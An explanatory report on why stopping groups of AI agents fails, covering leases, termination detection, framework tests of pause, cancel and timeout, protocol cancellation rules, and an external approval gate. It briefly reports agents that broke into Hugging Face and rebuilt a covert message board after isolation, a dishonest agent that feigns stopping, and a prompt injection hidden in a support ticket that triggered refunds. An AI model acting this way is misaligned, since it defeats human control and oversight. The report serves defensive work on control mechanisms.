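The car subagent receives the stop at 10.3 seconds and passes it on. The insurance agent receives it at 10.6 and sends an acknowledgement, which the car subagent receives at 10.9. The harness gets the final acknowledgement at 11.2 and can then show "Stopped". The harness doesn't need a record of the insurance agent, because the car subagent has one.

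Every parent needs a complete list of its children. It has to add a child to the list before sending the start message, or a crash between the two steps could leave a running child that is missing from the list. The network may also deliver the stop before the start message, so the child's machine has to record the stop and not start the child when the start message arrives.

Waiting for every subagent to stop takes time. In Argus, a language and system for distributed programs developed at MIT in the 1980s, a parent normally pauses while its children work, but Argus doesn't wait for them when it aborts a task. Walker (1984) explains in *Orphan Detection in the Argus System* that the designers wanted quick aborts, and that tracking down every descendant across a network would delay them. The designers therefore accepted that an abort may leave orphans, which are pieces of work that continue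 after an ancestor has gone. A Stop button can respond quickly and still wait for every subagent if it shows "Stopping" in the meantime.

On a single computer, the operating system can help by ending a group of processes together. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation*, a developer's account of a bug in an agent framework, describes a test in which the user stopped a two-minute command. The browser showed the command as interrupted, but the command and the shell that had launched it were still running. Ending only the shell would not have been enough, because the processes it started can outlive it. The developers now launch each command in its own group and end the whole group, by force if it doesn't exit after a short grace period. Their test then checks that the process has ended, not only that the browser shows it as interrupted.

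No operating system tracks subagents as a group across several companies' machines, so a stop there depends on each subagent acknowledging it. If an agent crashes before acknowledging, its parent may wait forever. If an agent acknowledges but carries on, the harness reports a stop that didn't happen. When conventional code in each subagent's harness blocks the tools and sends the acknowledgement, the stop doesn't depend on the language model reporting truthfully.

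### Work whose parent has gone

A parent may crash before it passes on a stop. Suppose the car subagent's machine fails at 10.25 seconds, just after the subagent starts the insurance agent. The stop can't reach the insurance agent through the car subagent, and the harness has no record of where the insurance agent is running.

*Remote Procedure Call* (Nelson, 1981) studies this problem for programs that run procedures on other computers. In its first remedy, extermination, each machine adds every machine it calls to a list before making the call, and keeps the list in storage that survives a crash. When it restarts, it sends every machine on the list a request to end the work it had started there. Those machines do the same for any work they had passed on.

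Extermination adds almost no overhead in normal use, because a machine usually has to update the list only on its first call to another machine. But it works only once the machines involved are running and connected. If the car subagent's machine stays down, no machine contacts the insurance agent, and Nelson notes that recovery may then wait indefinitely.

Another of Nelson's methods avoids this wait by numbering periods of time, called epochs. When extermination fails, the machine that tried it starts a new epoch and puts the new number on all its messages. When another machine receives a number higher than its own, it ends all the work it is doing for other machines, orphaned or not, and adopts the new number. In a gentler version, it first checks whether the parents of that work are still alive.

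The new number eventually spreads to every machine. Nelson warns that a failed clean-up involving three machines could disturb thousands or millions. For a Stop button, a bigger drawback is that an orphan keeps running until the number reaches it, so the insurance agent could buy a policy in the meantime.

Argus shares information about aborted work in a similar but more selective way. Every piece of work has an identifier that includes the identifiers of all its ancestors. Each machine keeps a list of aborted work and attaches it to every message it sends. The receiving machine ends any local work that has an ancestor on the list before processing the message.

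Walker illustrates the purpose of this with two machines that should always hold the same number, initially 0. A task reads 0 on the first machine and sends a call to the second, but the network delays the call and the system aborts the task. Another task then changes both numbers to 1. The delayed call arrives with the information that the number is 0, but the second machine now holds 1. The second machine discards the call because the task that changed the numbers brought the list from the first machine. Without the list, the orphan would act on contradictory information.

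So Argus ends an orphan before it can see inconsistent data, which is enough for most of what a database does. An orphan's changes to ordinary Argus data never become permanent, because they would need the approval of a parent that no longer exists. Walker concedes that some effects can't be taken back, such as text printed on a user's terminal. An AI agent's actions normally have effects of this kind. An insurer won't cancel a policy just because the agent that bought it was an orphan. An agent that deals only with the insurer may also never receive the list.

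The lists also grow without limit. *Performance Measurement of Orphan Detection in the Argus System*, a thesis on the working system, calls the method impractical because it adds an unreasonable amount of data to messages. Walker's solution was to give all work a deadline so that machines could eventually delete old entries.

### Leases that run out

A lease is permission to act until a set time. An agent whose lease isn't renewed has to stop when it expires, even if no message can reach the agent. Nelson calls this method expiration. To stop a group of agents, the harness stops renewing their leases.

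The longest time until they fall silent depends on three quantities:

- *L* is the length of the lease.
- *ε* is the largest possible difference between two machines' clocks.
- *D* is the longest time a message can take.

In the worst case, the harness renews the lease just before the traveller presses Stop. The lease then ends *L* later by the harness's clock. The subagent's clock may be *ε* behind, so the subagent may go on acting for *L* + *ε*. A request that it sends at the last moment may take another *D* to arrive. The last new request therefore reaches an outside company no later than

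*L* + *ε* + *D*

after Stop. With a lease of 30 seconds, a clock difference of 0.5 seconds and a delay of 0.3 seconds, this is 30.8 seconds, or 40.8 on the example's clock.

The subagent could instead count 30 seconds from the moment the renewal arrives. The clocks then only have to run at nearly the same speed, not show the same time. But the renewal's delay extends the lease, so the limit becomes *L* + 2*D*, or 30.6 seconds, plus a tiny allowance for drift.

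The wait also depends on how often the subagent's machine checks for expired leases. In Nelson's design it checks once per lease length, so a lease may run out just after one check and go unnoticed until the next. The wait is therefore 2*L* + *ε*, or 60.5 seconds with these figures. A harness that checks before every tool call avoids the extra wait.

Leases solve the problem of the insurance agent if children inherit their parent's expiry time, as in Nelson's scheme. The insurance agent then stops acting when the car subagent does, even though the harness has no record of it and the stop never reached it. If each agent could instead give its children a fresh 30 seconds, each further level could add almost 30 seconds to the limit.

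Renewals have to come from the top for the same reason. In Argus, a machine whose work is close to its deadline queries the parent's machine to check whether the work is an orphan. The query goes up to the original task, and a new deadline comes back only if every ancestor is still healthy. The insurance agent is two steps below the harness, so a renewal takes four messages and up to 1.2 seconds. The agent has to request it at least 1.2 seconds before its lease runs out.

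A short lease stops agents sooner, but a brief network fault can end healthy work. Nelson suggests using a long lease, probably of minutes, and trying extermination first. The system waits for the leases to run out only if some machine doesn't respond. A harness could do the same. It would normally show "Stopped" at 11.2 seconds, once all acknowledgements arrive, but at 40.8 seconds if the car subagent's machine had failed.

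A lease works despite crashes and broken connections, but only if the program holding it stops when the lease expires. Even a program designed to do this can act too late. For example, it might check the lease with two seconds left, just before the laptop it runs on goes to sleep for an hour. When the laptop wakes, the program sends the request it had just approved. Argus guards against this by having the receiving machine discard any call whose deadline has passed. A hotel has no reason to check an agent's lease, so someone would have to add a check that requests pass through before reaching the hotel.

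### Counting messages

Passing a stop from parent to child works if only parents assign work, but subagents may also assign work to each other. Suppose the harness checks whether every agent has finished. The car subagent reports that it has. The insurance subagent then sends it a request to change the driver's name, and afterwards reports that it has finished too. Both subagents have now reported finishing, but the car subagent is working again.

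Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (1980), solve this by requiring an answer to every message that hands out work. They call the answer a signal. Each agent keeps two counts: messages it has received and not yet answered, and messages it has sent that others have not yet answered. It follows two rules:

- It may answer a message at any time, except for the oldest one it has not answered.
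- It answers the oldest one last, when it has finished its own work and has received an answer to everything it sent.

After that last answer, it may not send anything until it receives a new message.

The table shows the method with the harness and two other agents. In each cell, the first number counts messages received but not yet answered, and the second counts messages sent that still need an answer.

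| Event | Harness | Car subagent | Insurance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller asks the harness for a trip | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The harness asks the car subagent for a car | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The car subagent asks for insurance | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The harness sends the insurance agent the driver's age | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| The insurance agent answers the harness | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
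| The insurance agent finishes and answers the car subagent | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The car subagent finishes and answers the harness | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The harness finishes and answers the traveller | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

There are four messages and four signals. Three of each pass between the agents, and the others go to and from the traveller. The method always needs one signal per message, so it doubles the number of transmissions, although the signals can be very short.

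The harness can't announce the end too early. If each working agent is linked to the sender of its oldest unanswered message, the links form a tree with the traveller at the root. An agent leaves the tree only after all its messages have been answered, so it has no agents below it when it leaves. When the harness leaves, no agents remain in the tree. Dijkstra and Scholten also prove that the final signal always comes once the work has ended, provided each agent sends only a finite number of messages.

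The method only detects that work has ended, so to stop the agents, the harness must also tell them to stop working and assign no new work. If the stop reaches every agent after the fourth event in the table, the remaining four events follow as soon as the agents have obeyed. The method also covers work that agents pass to their peers, which a list of children would miss.

The proof assumes that no message is lost and no agent crashes. If the insurance agent crashed after the fourth event, the harness would wait forever, but it would not report a false stop. A dishonest agent can cause a false stop by sending its last signal and continuing to work, and the counts would look normal.

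### When "finished" is the wrong test

An agent can finish but leave behind something that acts later, such as an email scheduled for the next morning. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a scheduled job or a prepared operation at another company can still take effect when every process is idle. In two of their test runs, the system cancelled the task but did nothing else, and an effect scheduled earlier went through both times.

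A task can also stop while its agent keeps working. A travel company might use one car rental agent for many customers. If one customer presses Stop, the agent should drop that customer's booking and keep working on the others. The agent never becomes idle, so checking whether it is idle would never show that the customer's task had stopped.

Zhu and Wang ask whether a particular person's permission can still lead to a new effect. Their method records which permission each piece of work relies on. When someone withdraws permission, a shared agent may continue a job only if another valid permission covers it, and it has to record the change. Otherwise, an agent shared by two customers could keep using the first customer's withdrawn permission while appearing to rely on the second's.

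Their system gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the permission can't cause anything new, and "not quiescent" means that something is known to be active. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for instance because a company doesn't reveal what is in its queue. Waiting alone never turns "indeterminate" into "quiescent". The verdict holds even if the agents lie, but it depends on the checks placed where effects happen being trustworthy, and on someone having listed every such place.

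### Bad data that other agents have read

Agents can also influence each other by reading the same files. For example, *Airlock* reports that OpenAI meant to keep apart the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the agents used a shared software repository as a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A stop passed from parent to child would not reach agents linked only through shared files.

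*Airlock* presents a system for stopping the spread of faults through shared data. A program on each machine handles every message, file and device command, and logs what each agent reads. After an alert about a faulty output, Airlock finds every agent that read the output, every agent that read something those agents then produced, and so on. It can pause all these agents or only withdraw their permission for consequential actions. The study covers faults, such as outdated data and misleading web page text, and agents that misbehave without trying to evade Airlock. It excludes agents that attack the controls, and it assumes the logging programs can be trusted.

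In the main example, an assistant answers questions and switches a desk lamp, using a device schedule from a planning agent. A separate automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule. The researchers put an error in the schedule and gave the alert either early, before the assistant had read the schedule, or late, 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By the late alert, the assistant had typically carried out 7 faulty lamp commands, and 13 more would follow if nobody intervened. The first of those would come 7.6 seconds after the alert, so there was no queued command to cancel when the alert arrived.

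The table gives averages over five runs.

| Response to the alert | Faulty lamp commands after a late alert | Correct answers out of 45 after an early alert | Automation commands after a late alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| Block only the faulty schedule | 13 | 45 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace readers and pause them | 0 | 9 | 10 |
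| Trace readers and withdraw lamp permission | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule worked perfectly before the assistant had read it and had no effect afterwards. Stopping the team protected the lamp but shut down the assistant, even after an early alert, when the assistant could still have answered every question correctly. Tracing also blocked all the faulty lamp commands, but after an early alert it did much worse than blocking the schedule. Its average of 9 correct answers comes from the one run in five in which tracing acted before the assistant read the schedule.

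After a late alert, tracing and pausing the readers had the same results as stopping the team, because the assistant was the only reader and its memory already contained the error. Withdrawing only the lamp permission let the assistant keep talking, but about 33 of its answers relied on the faulty schedule. Airlock doesn't repair an agent's memory, so an assistant restarted with the same memory would repeat the mistake.

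The benefit of tracing is clearer in a larger test with seven agents, which ran scripted programs instead of language models. A run counted as clean if no faulty effect went through after the alert.

| Response to the alert | Clean runs out of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block only the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task that could depend on it | 54 | 38% |
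| Trace readers and pause them | 54 | 83% |
| Trace readers and make the cheapest sufficient cut | 54 | 100% |

Here the fault had often spread to another team, so stopping one team usually failed. Stopping everything that might have used the faulty output succeeded, but it also ended most of the healthy work.

The researchers also ran the system with real language models and lamps in a set of meeting rooms where one calendar entry was wrong. The model that read the entry treated it as correct in every run. After the alert, both versions of Airlock blocked every wrong lamp command and announcement. When the error affected the whole plan, pausing the readers left all six user questions unanswered, while the narrower cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

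In these comparisons, the researchers supplied the alert and named the faulty output, but real alerts may identify only a symptom. In a test of 36 runs with symptom-only alerts, 27 were clean. The other nine all came from one workflow, in which a faulty plan had fed several branches and Airlock started from the wrong agent. Tracing can also mark too much, because an agent may read something without relying on it. When three coding agents revised a document together, three uses of an outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board.

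### Confirming that everything has stopped

For the narrower cut, Airlock reports a fault as contained only after every machine involved has confirmed its restrictions and the coordinator has read each machine's log up to that confirmation. The restrictions must also block every path from the faulty data to a protected device. The logs then form something like a consistent cut, with no missing entry that could show another reader. In the main tests, containment took a median of 0.18 seconds.

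The coordinator is a single program, and it can't keep up with many agents. The tests ran a 63-agent workflow 22 times, dividing it among 16, 32 or 63 simulated sites on two computers. With 63 sites, log entries typically took 52 to 91 seconds to reach the coordinator. Airlock still chose what to block within about half a second in most cases, but it was using logs that were far out of date.

None of the 22 runs reached confirmed containment. Airlock didn't report containment in any of them, and it marked the alerts it couldn't yet match to a log entry as indeterminate, so someone watching the screen would not have been misled. It also lifted no restriction early, but in 21 runs at least one faulty effect still went through after the alert. The researchers put the practical limit of this version at roughly ten agents on three computers and suggest dividing the log reading among several coordinators.

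## What do current agent frameworks and protocols do on Stop?

The methods for stopping a group of agents rely on each harness to start nothing new once a stop reaches it. Many developers build their harness on a framework, a library that runs the loop, calls the tools and supplies functions for pausing, cancelling and setting time limits. When Khan tested six widely used frameworks in July 2026, all six let some effects through after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

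### Four rules for a stop

Khan begins by writing down what a user would expect from these functions:

- B1: While a run is paused for approval, none of the effects under the user's control happens.
- B2: An effect that the user rejects never happens.
- B3: When a run resumes, each intended effect still happens at most once.
- B4: Once the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout take effect, no further effect of the run happens.

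An effect "happens" when it passes its commit point, so a tool may go on computing after a stop as long as it sends nothing. The four rules only forbid things, so a harness that held back every action forever would satisfy them all.

The frameworks' maintainers don't promise any of this. Khan infers the rules from function names and from documentation, such as LangGraph's offer to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". The "graph" is the whole workflow, so a reader could easily conclude everything pauses. Khan calls the failures a mismatch between what users are led to expect and what they get, and leaves it to each framework's maintainers to say which are bugs.

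### How the tests worked

Khan tested these versions:

- LangGraph 1.2.7
- LangGraph.js 1.4.7, the JavaScript edition of LangGraph
- LlamaIndex Workflows, in llama-index-core 0.14.23
- Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0, the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel
- OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7
- CrewAI 1.15.1

Each test is a small program with fixed steps and no language model. A tool that adds a line to a log stands in for a real effect, so the log records when and how many times the effect happened. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure. Every verdict was the same in at least three computing environments.

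The log is on the same machine as the agent, so no message can get lost. The agent's side could therefore have prevented every failure in these tests, unlike the hotel booking, which had already been sent when the traveller pressed Stop.

Khan is the study's only author and also publishes SoundGate, a program that repairs the failures from outside the framework, so independent replication would help. The results apply to particular releases, and Khan checked a second release only for LangGraph.

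### While a person is deciding

In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, another action from the same model reply went ahead while the first one waited. For example, if an agent asks a traveller to approve a hotel booking and the same reply contains a call that emails the itinerary to a friend, the email will already have gone by the time the traveller rejects the hotel. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause before the action to test.

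Answering faster doesn't help, because the neighbouring action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver the answer. In one demonstration with a real web request, the request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, each of which starts every step that is ready. To test what a pause covers, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight steps, each with one approval and one to three effects. All 577 effects in the same round as the approval happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in a later round did, and neither did any of the 363 that came after the approval on the same path. A pause in LangGraph therefore prevents new rounds but doesn't stop the current one.

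These figures also suggest putting every consequential action directly behind its own approval. Khan's tests put the approval on one branch and the effect on another, so they show that a pause doesn't extend to neighbouring branches, but not that a tool runs before its own approval. Whether letting a neighbouring branch continue breaks a reasonable expectation depends on the action. The traveller probably doesn't mind if the agent checks the weather while they think about the hotel, but they would mind if it sent an email announcing the hotel.

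### After a cancellation

In the cancellation test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was working. The framework failed if the caller saw the cancellation and the tool's effect happened afterwards.

All five Python frameworks failed when the tool ran on a worker thread. LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI SDK passed when the same tool was asynchronous code. Khan reports no asynchronous result for LlamaIndex or CrewAI. LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous code.

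The difference comes from the programming languages. In asynchronous Python, one loop runs many tasks, switching to another whenever the current one has to wait. To cancel a task, Python raises an error inside it at the point where it is waiting. If the hotel tool is waiting for a price list, it normally ends there and never reaches the line that books the room.

Some older or simpler code would freeze the loop while it waits, so developers run it in a separate worker thread. Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside, so cancelling ends only the task that was waiting for the thread's result. The caller sees a cancelled run, but the thread still gets its price list and books the room.

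Node, which runs JavaScript on servers, handles asynchronous work with objects called promises, which outside code can't interrupt. A program can send an abort signal, but the signal stops a tool only if the tool's code checks for it. In Khan's test, LangGraph.js acknowledged the signal, but the tool's effect happened anyway.

What Stop does thus depends on the tool's code, which the user can't see. Even in the version that passed, cancelling the asynchronous Python code after it has sent the booking only ends the wait for the reply.

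### Timeouts and repeated effects

A time limit stops a run automatically, and the frameworks differ most in how they enforce one. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan used the programming language's own timeout. The caller received a timeout, but the action still took effect afterward. LangGraph.js failed in the same way, while LlamaIndex passed.

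CrewAI let the tool finish and take effect before reporting the timeout. This technically satisfies B4, because no effect came after the report, but the time limit didn't prevent the effect, and the caller had to wait for the tool to finish. The OpenAI SDK stopped asynchronous tools in time and refused to accept a time limit on a synchronous tool, where it couldn't have enforced one. The refusal is useful because the developer learns about the problem when setting up the tool rather than after a payment has gone through.

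Effects can also happen twice. Suppose one step of a workflow emails a client and then asks for approval to send an invoice. Once somebody approves, LangGraph and LangGraph.js run the step again from the start, so the client gets a second email. LangGraph's documentation mentions this. LlamaIndex, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI SDK keep a record of finished work and didn't repeat it. Khan couldn't test CrewAI for this because it can't save the state of a run that includes tools.

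Khan also reported a less predictable fault to LangGraph's developers. If the program crashes while saving its state, one machine may repeat a completed step after the restart while another doesn't, even though both crashed at the same point. Several other developers reproduced the repeated effect.

### How often models trigger the approval failure

An action can still run despite a pause on another action only if the two start together. This can happen when a developer designs the workflow that way or when a model puts several tool calls in one reply.

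Khan wrote ten tasks that each involved one risky tool and two harmless ones, and ran each task 100 times per model. Among the runs that used the risky tool, GPT-4o called it together with a harmless one in 14 per cent, Llama 3.3 70B in 8 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 per cent. DeepSeek V4-flash never called them together in 975 runs.

Khan then connected live models to real frameworks, using three tasks especially likely to produce the problem. The program put the approval on one branch and the risky action on another. Each row of the table covers 300 runs.

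| Model | Framework | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LangGraph | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LangGraph | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | LangGraph | 26 |
| DeepSeek | LangGraph | 0 |
| GPT-4o | LangGraph.js | 143 |
| GPT-4o | LlamaIndex | 121 |

In the four LangGraph rows for Python, the effect happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or about 18 per cent. It happened whenever a model made the calls together, as the framework tests predicted. The 18 per cent therefore measures how often the models did so on three selected tasks, and is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

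Models did this much less often on tasks that Khan didn't write. In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 replies that included at least one action needing approval, and none of these also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more changes into the same reply in nine of its 52 cases, and Claude never did. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Khan concludes that the gap is largely latent, meaning the frameworks allow the failure but models seldom trigger it.

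That protection depends on the model's usual behavior, which changes with some tasks. When Khan chose jobs with two separate consequences, such as releasing software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs aren't rare. The reference solutions for 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its behavior is a poor guide to that of current models.

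An attacker can trigger the failure. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and ran four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went through while the framework was waiting for approval.

### What users have reported

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports from other people of these kinds of failure, all in the trackers for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Five concern several approvals at once, six concern work that a resumed run repeated, and two concern cancellation.

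The reports confirm that people run into repeated work and runs that won't stop. They are weaker evidence of the approval failure, because the five reports show that the framework mishandles parallel approvals, but none describes an action that went ahead while somebody was deciding. Users may not notice when this happens, as Khan suggests, or it may be rare. The number 13 isn't enough to tell which, because nobody knows how many runs it comes from.

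LlamaIndex passed Khan's timeout test, but one of the cancellation reports describes a LlamaIndex program that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout. A pass therefore shows only that the framework stopped the tool used in the test.

### Would a more durable engine help?

Developers who want more reliable agents often use a durable-execution engine, which records the result of each completed step so that a program can resume after a crash. Khan ran the same four kinds of test on Temporal (server version 1.31.2), a well-known durable-execution engine.

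Temporal did not repeat a finished step's effect when Khan shut the program down during the approval pause and started a new copy. The new copy rebuilt its state from the full history, and Temporal reused the step's recorded result. However, Khan had turned off automatic retries. With retries on, Temporal could run a step again if the step had its effect and then crashed before reporting back, so the receiver would still have to recognise the repeat.

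The other three problems remained. A neighbouring action went ahead while the program waited for approval, and some effects happened after the caller had seen a timeout.

Cancellation depended on heartbeats, short messages that a running step sends to Temporal and through which it receives cancellations. A step that sent heartbeats stopped without having any effect, while one that sent none kept running and had its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Khan doesn't call any of this a mismatch. Temporal's documentation says cancellation needs the step's cooperation, and it doesn't suggest that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others.

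### A command that outlived its cancellation

Stopping an agent is routine. In one person's logs from the harness Joshi built, the person stopped 40 turns, and 320 ran to completion.

Joshi ran the three trials of the aborted command in the harness's one-shot mode, which carries out a single instruction and exits. A scripted program replaced the model and requested a 30-second command. Four seconds in, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to stop a program in a terminal. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion". It then waited while the command finished and produced its side effect, and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which conventionally means success.

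The harness started nothing new after the stop, so it followed Joshi's rule. But it broke Khan's B4, because an effect occurred after the report that the command had ended. The exit code of 0 could also mislead another program. For example, a nightly script that had launched the agent would have interpreted it as a normal finish.

Killing the harness outright worked better. When Joshi did this after four seconds, the command ended too in all three runs. But processes that tools start can outlive the harness. In 15 of 88 one-shot runs, some were still alive one second after it exited.

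A time limit failed similarly in the one run that tested it. The harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running, took effect and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

These tests show that a developer can set out to make Stop reliable, write tests for it, and still ship a harness that reports a running command as aborted. They cover one private harness, and its builder ran them, so they can't establish how common the fault is.

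### What the protocols promise

A framework controls code on the agent's side. When a tool or another agent runs on someone else's server, the harness has to send that server a stop request, and the protocol between them defines what the request means.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools, dates from 28 July 2026. The protocol's *Cancellation* recommends that a server stop working on a cancelled request, but the server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it, or can't cancel it.

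The harness receives no report of which of these happened. Under the rules, the server should not answer a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any answer that arrives anyway. Ignoring it is unfortunate in the hotel booking, because a late answer may be the first evidence that the traveller has a room. These rules are only recommendations, so a harness can keep the answer for its records.

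When an agent uses a tool over the web, the client cancels a request by closing the connection on which it expects the reply. The server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so it can't distinguish a network fault from a deliberate Stop. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that this version of the protocol also removed sessions, which had linked a client's separate messages. As a result, a separate cancel message can't reach a request made under this version, according to the protocol's guide to its Ruby library.

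A cancellation that arrives doesn't necessarily end the work either. The Ruby library doesn't force a tool's code to stop, so a long-running tool has to keep checking whether someone has cancelled it. The Model Context Protocol's C# library likewise passes a cancellation signal to the tool so that its code can stop. A tool that never checks will keep running, as it does in Node.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for longer jobs. The server returns an identifier for the job, which the client uses to check progress. If the client cancels, the server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the job. The job may still show as "working" afterwards, and it may end as "completed".

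The extension lets the client delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. That is convenient for a task like fetching a weather forecast, but when the outcome matters, as with a payment, the harness should keep the task's identifier and keep checking until the status is final. It shouldn't wait too long to check, because the server may delete a task once its stated lifetime is over.

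The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), required the server to return a task's final state when the task was cancelled. The new version returns an empty acknowledgement, which gives the client less information but doesn't require the server to report a final state while the work may still be winding down.

Agent2Agent is a standard that lets agents built by different companies give each other tasks. Version 1.0 has a request named CancelTask, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* describes the result: "If supported one should expect no more task updates for the task." "If supported" means that success isn't guaranteed. The rest of the sentence covers only updates, not effects, so an agent that stops sending updates may still be working.

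Agent2Agent also cancels one task at a time, so a cancellation doesn't reach agents that have already used the task's output. *Airlock* compared its own method with the built-in controls of Agent2Agent and LangGraph. Those controls either contained at most a third of the faults or kept at most 16 per cent of the healthy work without redoing it.

Agno, a framework that can offer its agents to others through Agent2Agent, marks a task "canceled" when it receives a cancellation request. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* warns that this only "acknowledges cancellation intent" and doesn't prove that the worker has stopped. Agno can sometimes record the cancellation before the run begins. Agents that Agno itself calls on a remote server don't support cancellation requests.

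In the Model Context Protocol's extension, a "cancelled" task is one that ended before completion, which is more than Agno's similar word means. A harness that receives both statuses should keep checking the task in Agno, but can treat the extension's status as final. Even a final status doesn't show what the task did before it ended. A travel service, for example, could have booked the room and been interrupted just before it finished.

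## Can a gate outside the agent make a stop hold?

In the frameworks that Khan tested, the same program ran the work and was responsible for pausing or cancelling it, and it failed to block some effects. With a gate, a separate program decides whether each action goes ahead. Before a tool books a room or sends an email, it must send a request to the gate, and it proceeds only if the gate returns "release". To stop the agent, the harness signals the gate to release nothing more.

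### Wait, leak or ask

Take again the model reply with two tool calls, a hotel booking that needs the traveller's approval and an email of the itinerary to a friend. Khan makes two assumptions about the framework that runs them:

- Different branches of one step can run at the same time, and each branch's effects pass their commit points independently.
- An approval pauses only its own branch, and nobody can decide it until the step returns control to the program that delivers decisions.

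If an action that needs approval shares a step with another effect, at least one of the following must then be true:

- The other effects in the step wait until somebody has decided every approval in it.
- Some other effect happens while the approval is pending.
- Every effect waits for a verdict from a component that checks the current decisions and doesn't run on the step's own schedule.

Under the proof's two assumptions, the email can reach its commit point before anyone has decided about the hotel. If nothing makes the email wait, it goes out during the pause. If the step's own schedule makes it wait, the same rule holds back every other effect in the step, so they can no longer run while the approval is pending. Anything else that makes the email wait is the separate component.

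This doesn't show that the component has to be outside the framework. A framework could include one, or it could make the other effects wait, which would be slower, though none of the six does. Khan prefers an outside gate because a company may use several frameworks, each of which would need its own repair, and a later update could undo any of those repairs.

The result concerns approvals, but the options are similar when a framework cancels a tool running on a worker thread. The framework can wait for the thread before reporting the stop, as CrewAI did with its time limit. It can report the stop and let the effect happen afterwards. Or something outside the thread can block the effect.

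### SoundGate's rules

Khan's own gate, SoundGate, takes the third option. A tool that wants to act sends it the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then goes through these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
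4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

A cancellation also discards everything SoundGate is holding for that run. A hold affects only the held action, so the agent can keep reading web pages while an email waits.

Suppose the traveller's harness and subagent both use the gate, with the same run name, and the traveller's Stop reaches it at 10.1 seconds. The gate released the hotel booking at 9.6 and the email at 9.9, so Stop is too late for those. At 10.2 the subagent asks to rent the car. The stop hasn't reached the subagent yet, but it has reached the gate, which blocks the request. The gate would also block requests from the insurance agent that the harness had no record of, if that agent used the gate under the same run name. To take effect, the stop now has to reach only the gate instead of every agent.

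SoundGate processes one request at a time, so a cancellation always comes either before or after a given release, as with the coordinator's log in two-phase commit.

The rule about repeats works only if a repeated action has the same key as the original. In Khan's tests, the developer writes the key, for example "refund" followed by the order number. A key calculated from the tool's inputs also works if the inputs are identical both times. But a model may word the same email differently on a second attempt, and SoundGate would then treat it as a new email and release it. If two different actions have the same key, the gate refuses the second, which somebody will probably notice.

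Refusing a repeat can also leave the agent without information it needs. If the harness crashes after the hotel has confirmed, the agent may try to book again and get a refusal with no confirmation number. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging every irreversible tool call with its result. After the agent restarts from a saved state, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call means the same thing as a logged one, the agent receives the stored result. If they differ in something important, such as the recipient, the gate blocks the new call and requires the agent to start a separate branch explicitly. This method can recognize a reworded repeat, but it relies on the model to judge correctly.

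If a crash happens between the release and the sending, SoundGate would refuse the second attempt as a repeat, although the hotel never received the first. SoundGate therefore prevents a double booking but doesn't guarantee that the traveller gets a room.

### What the proofs cover

Khan verified a mathematical model of SoundGate's rules. One proof covers requests that arrive one at a time. A second tool searched every possible order of events in small systems, the largest with about 75 million states, and found no violation. Another proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys.

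None of this proves that the actual program follows the model. To test that, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both, and their outputs and stored data matched after every one. For a system with two runs and two keys, a further test compared them on every operation in every reachable state, a total of 14,580 combinations. A separate tool checked the actual program with two threads competing for access.

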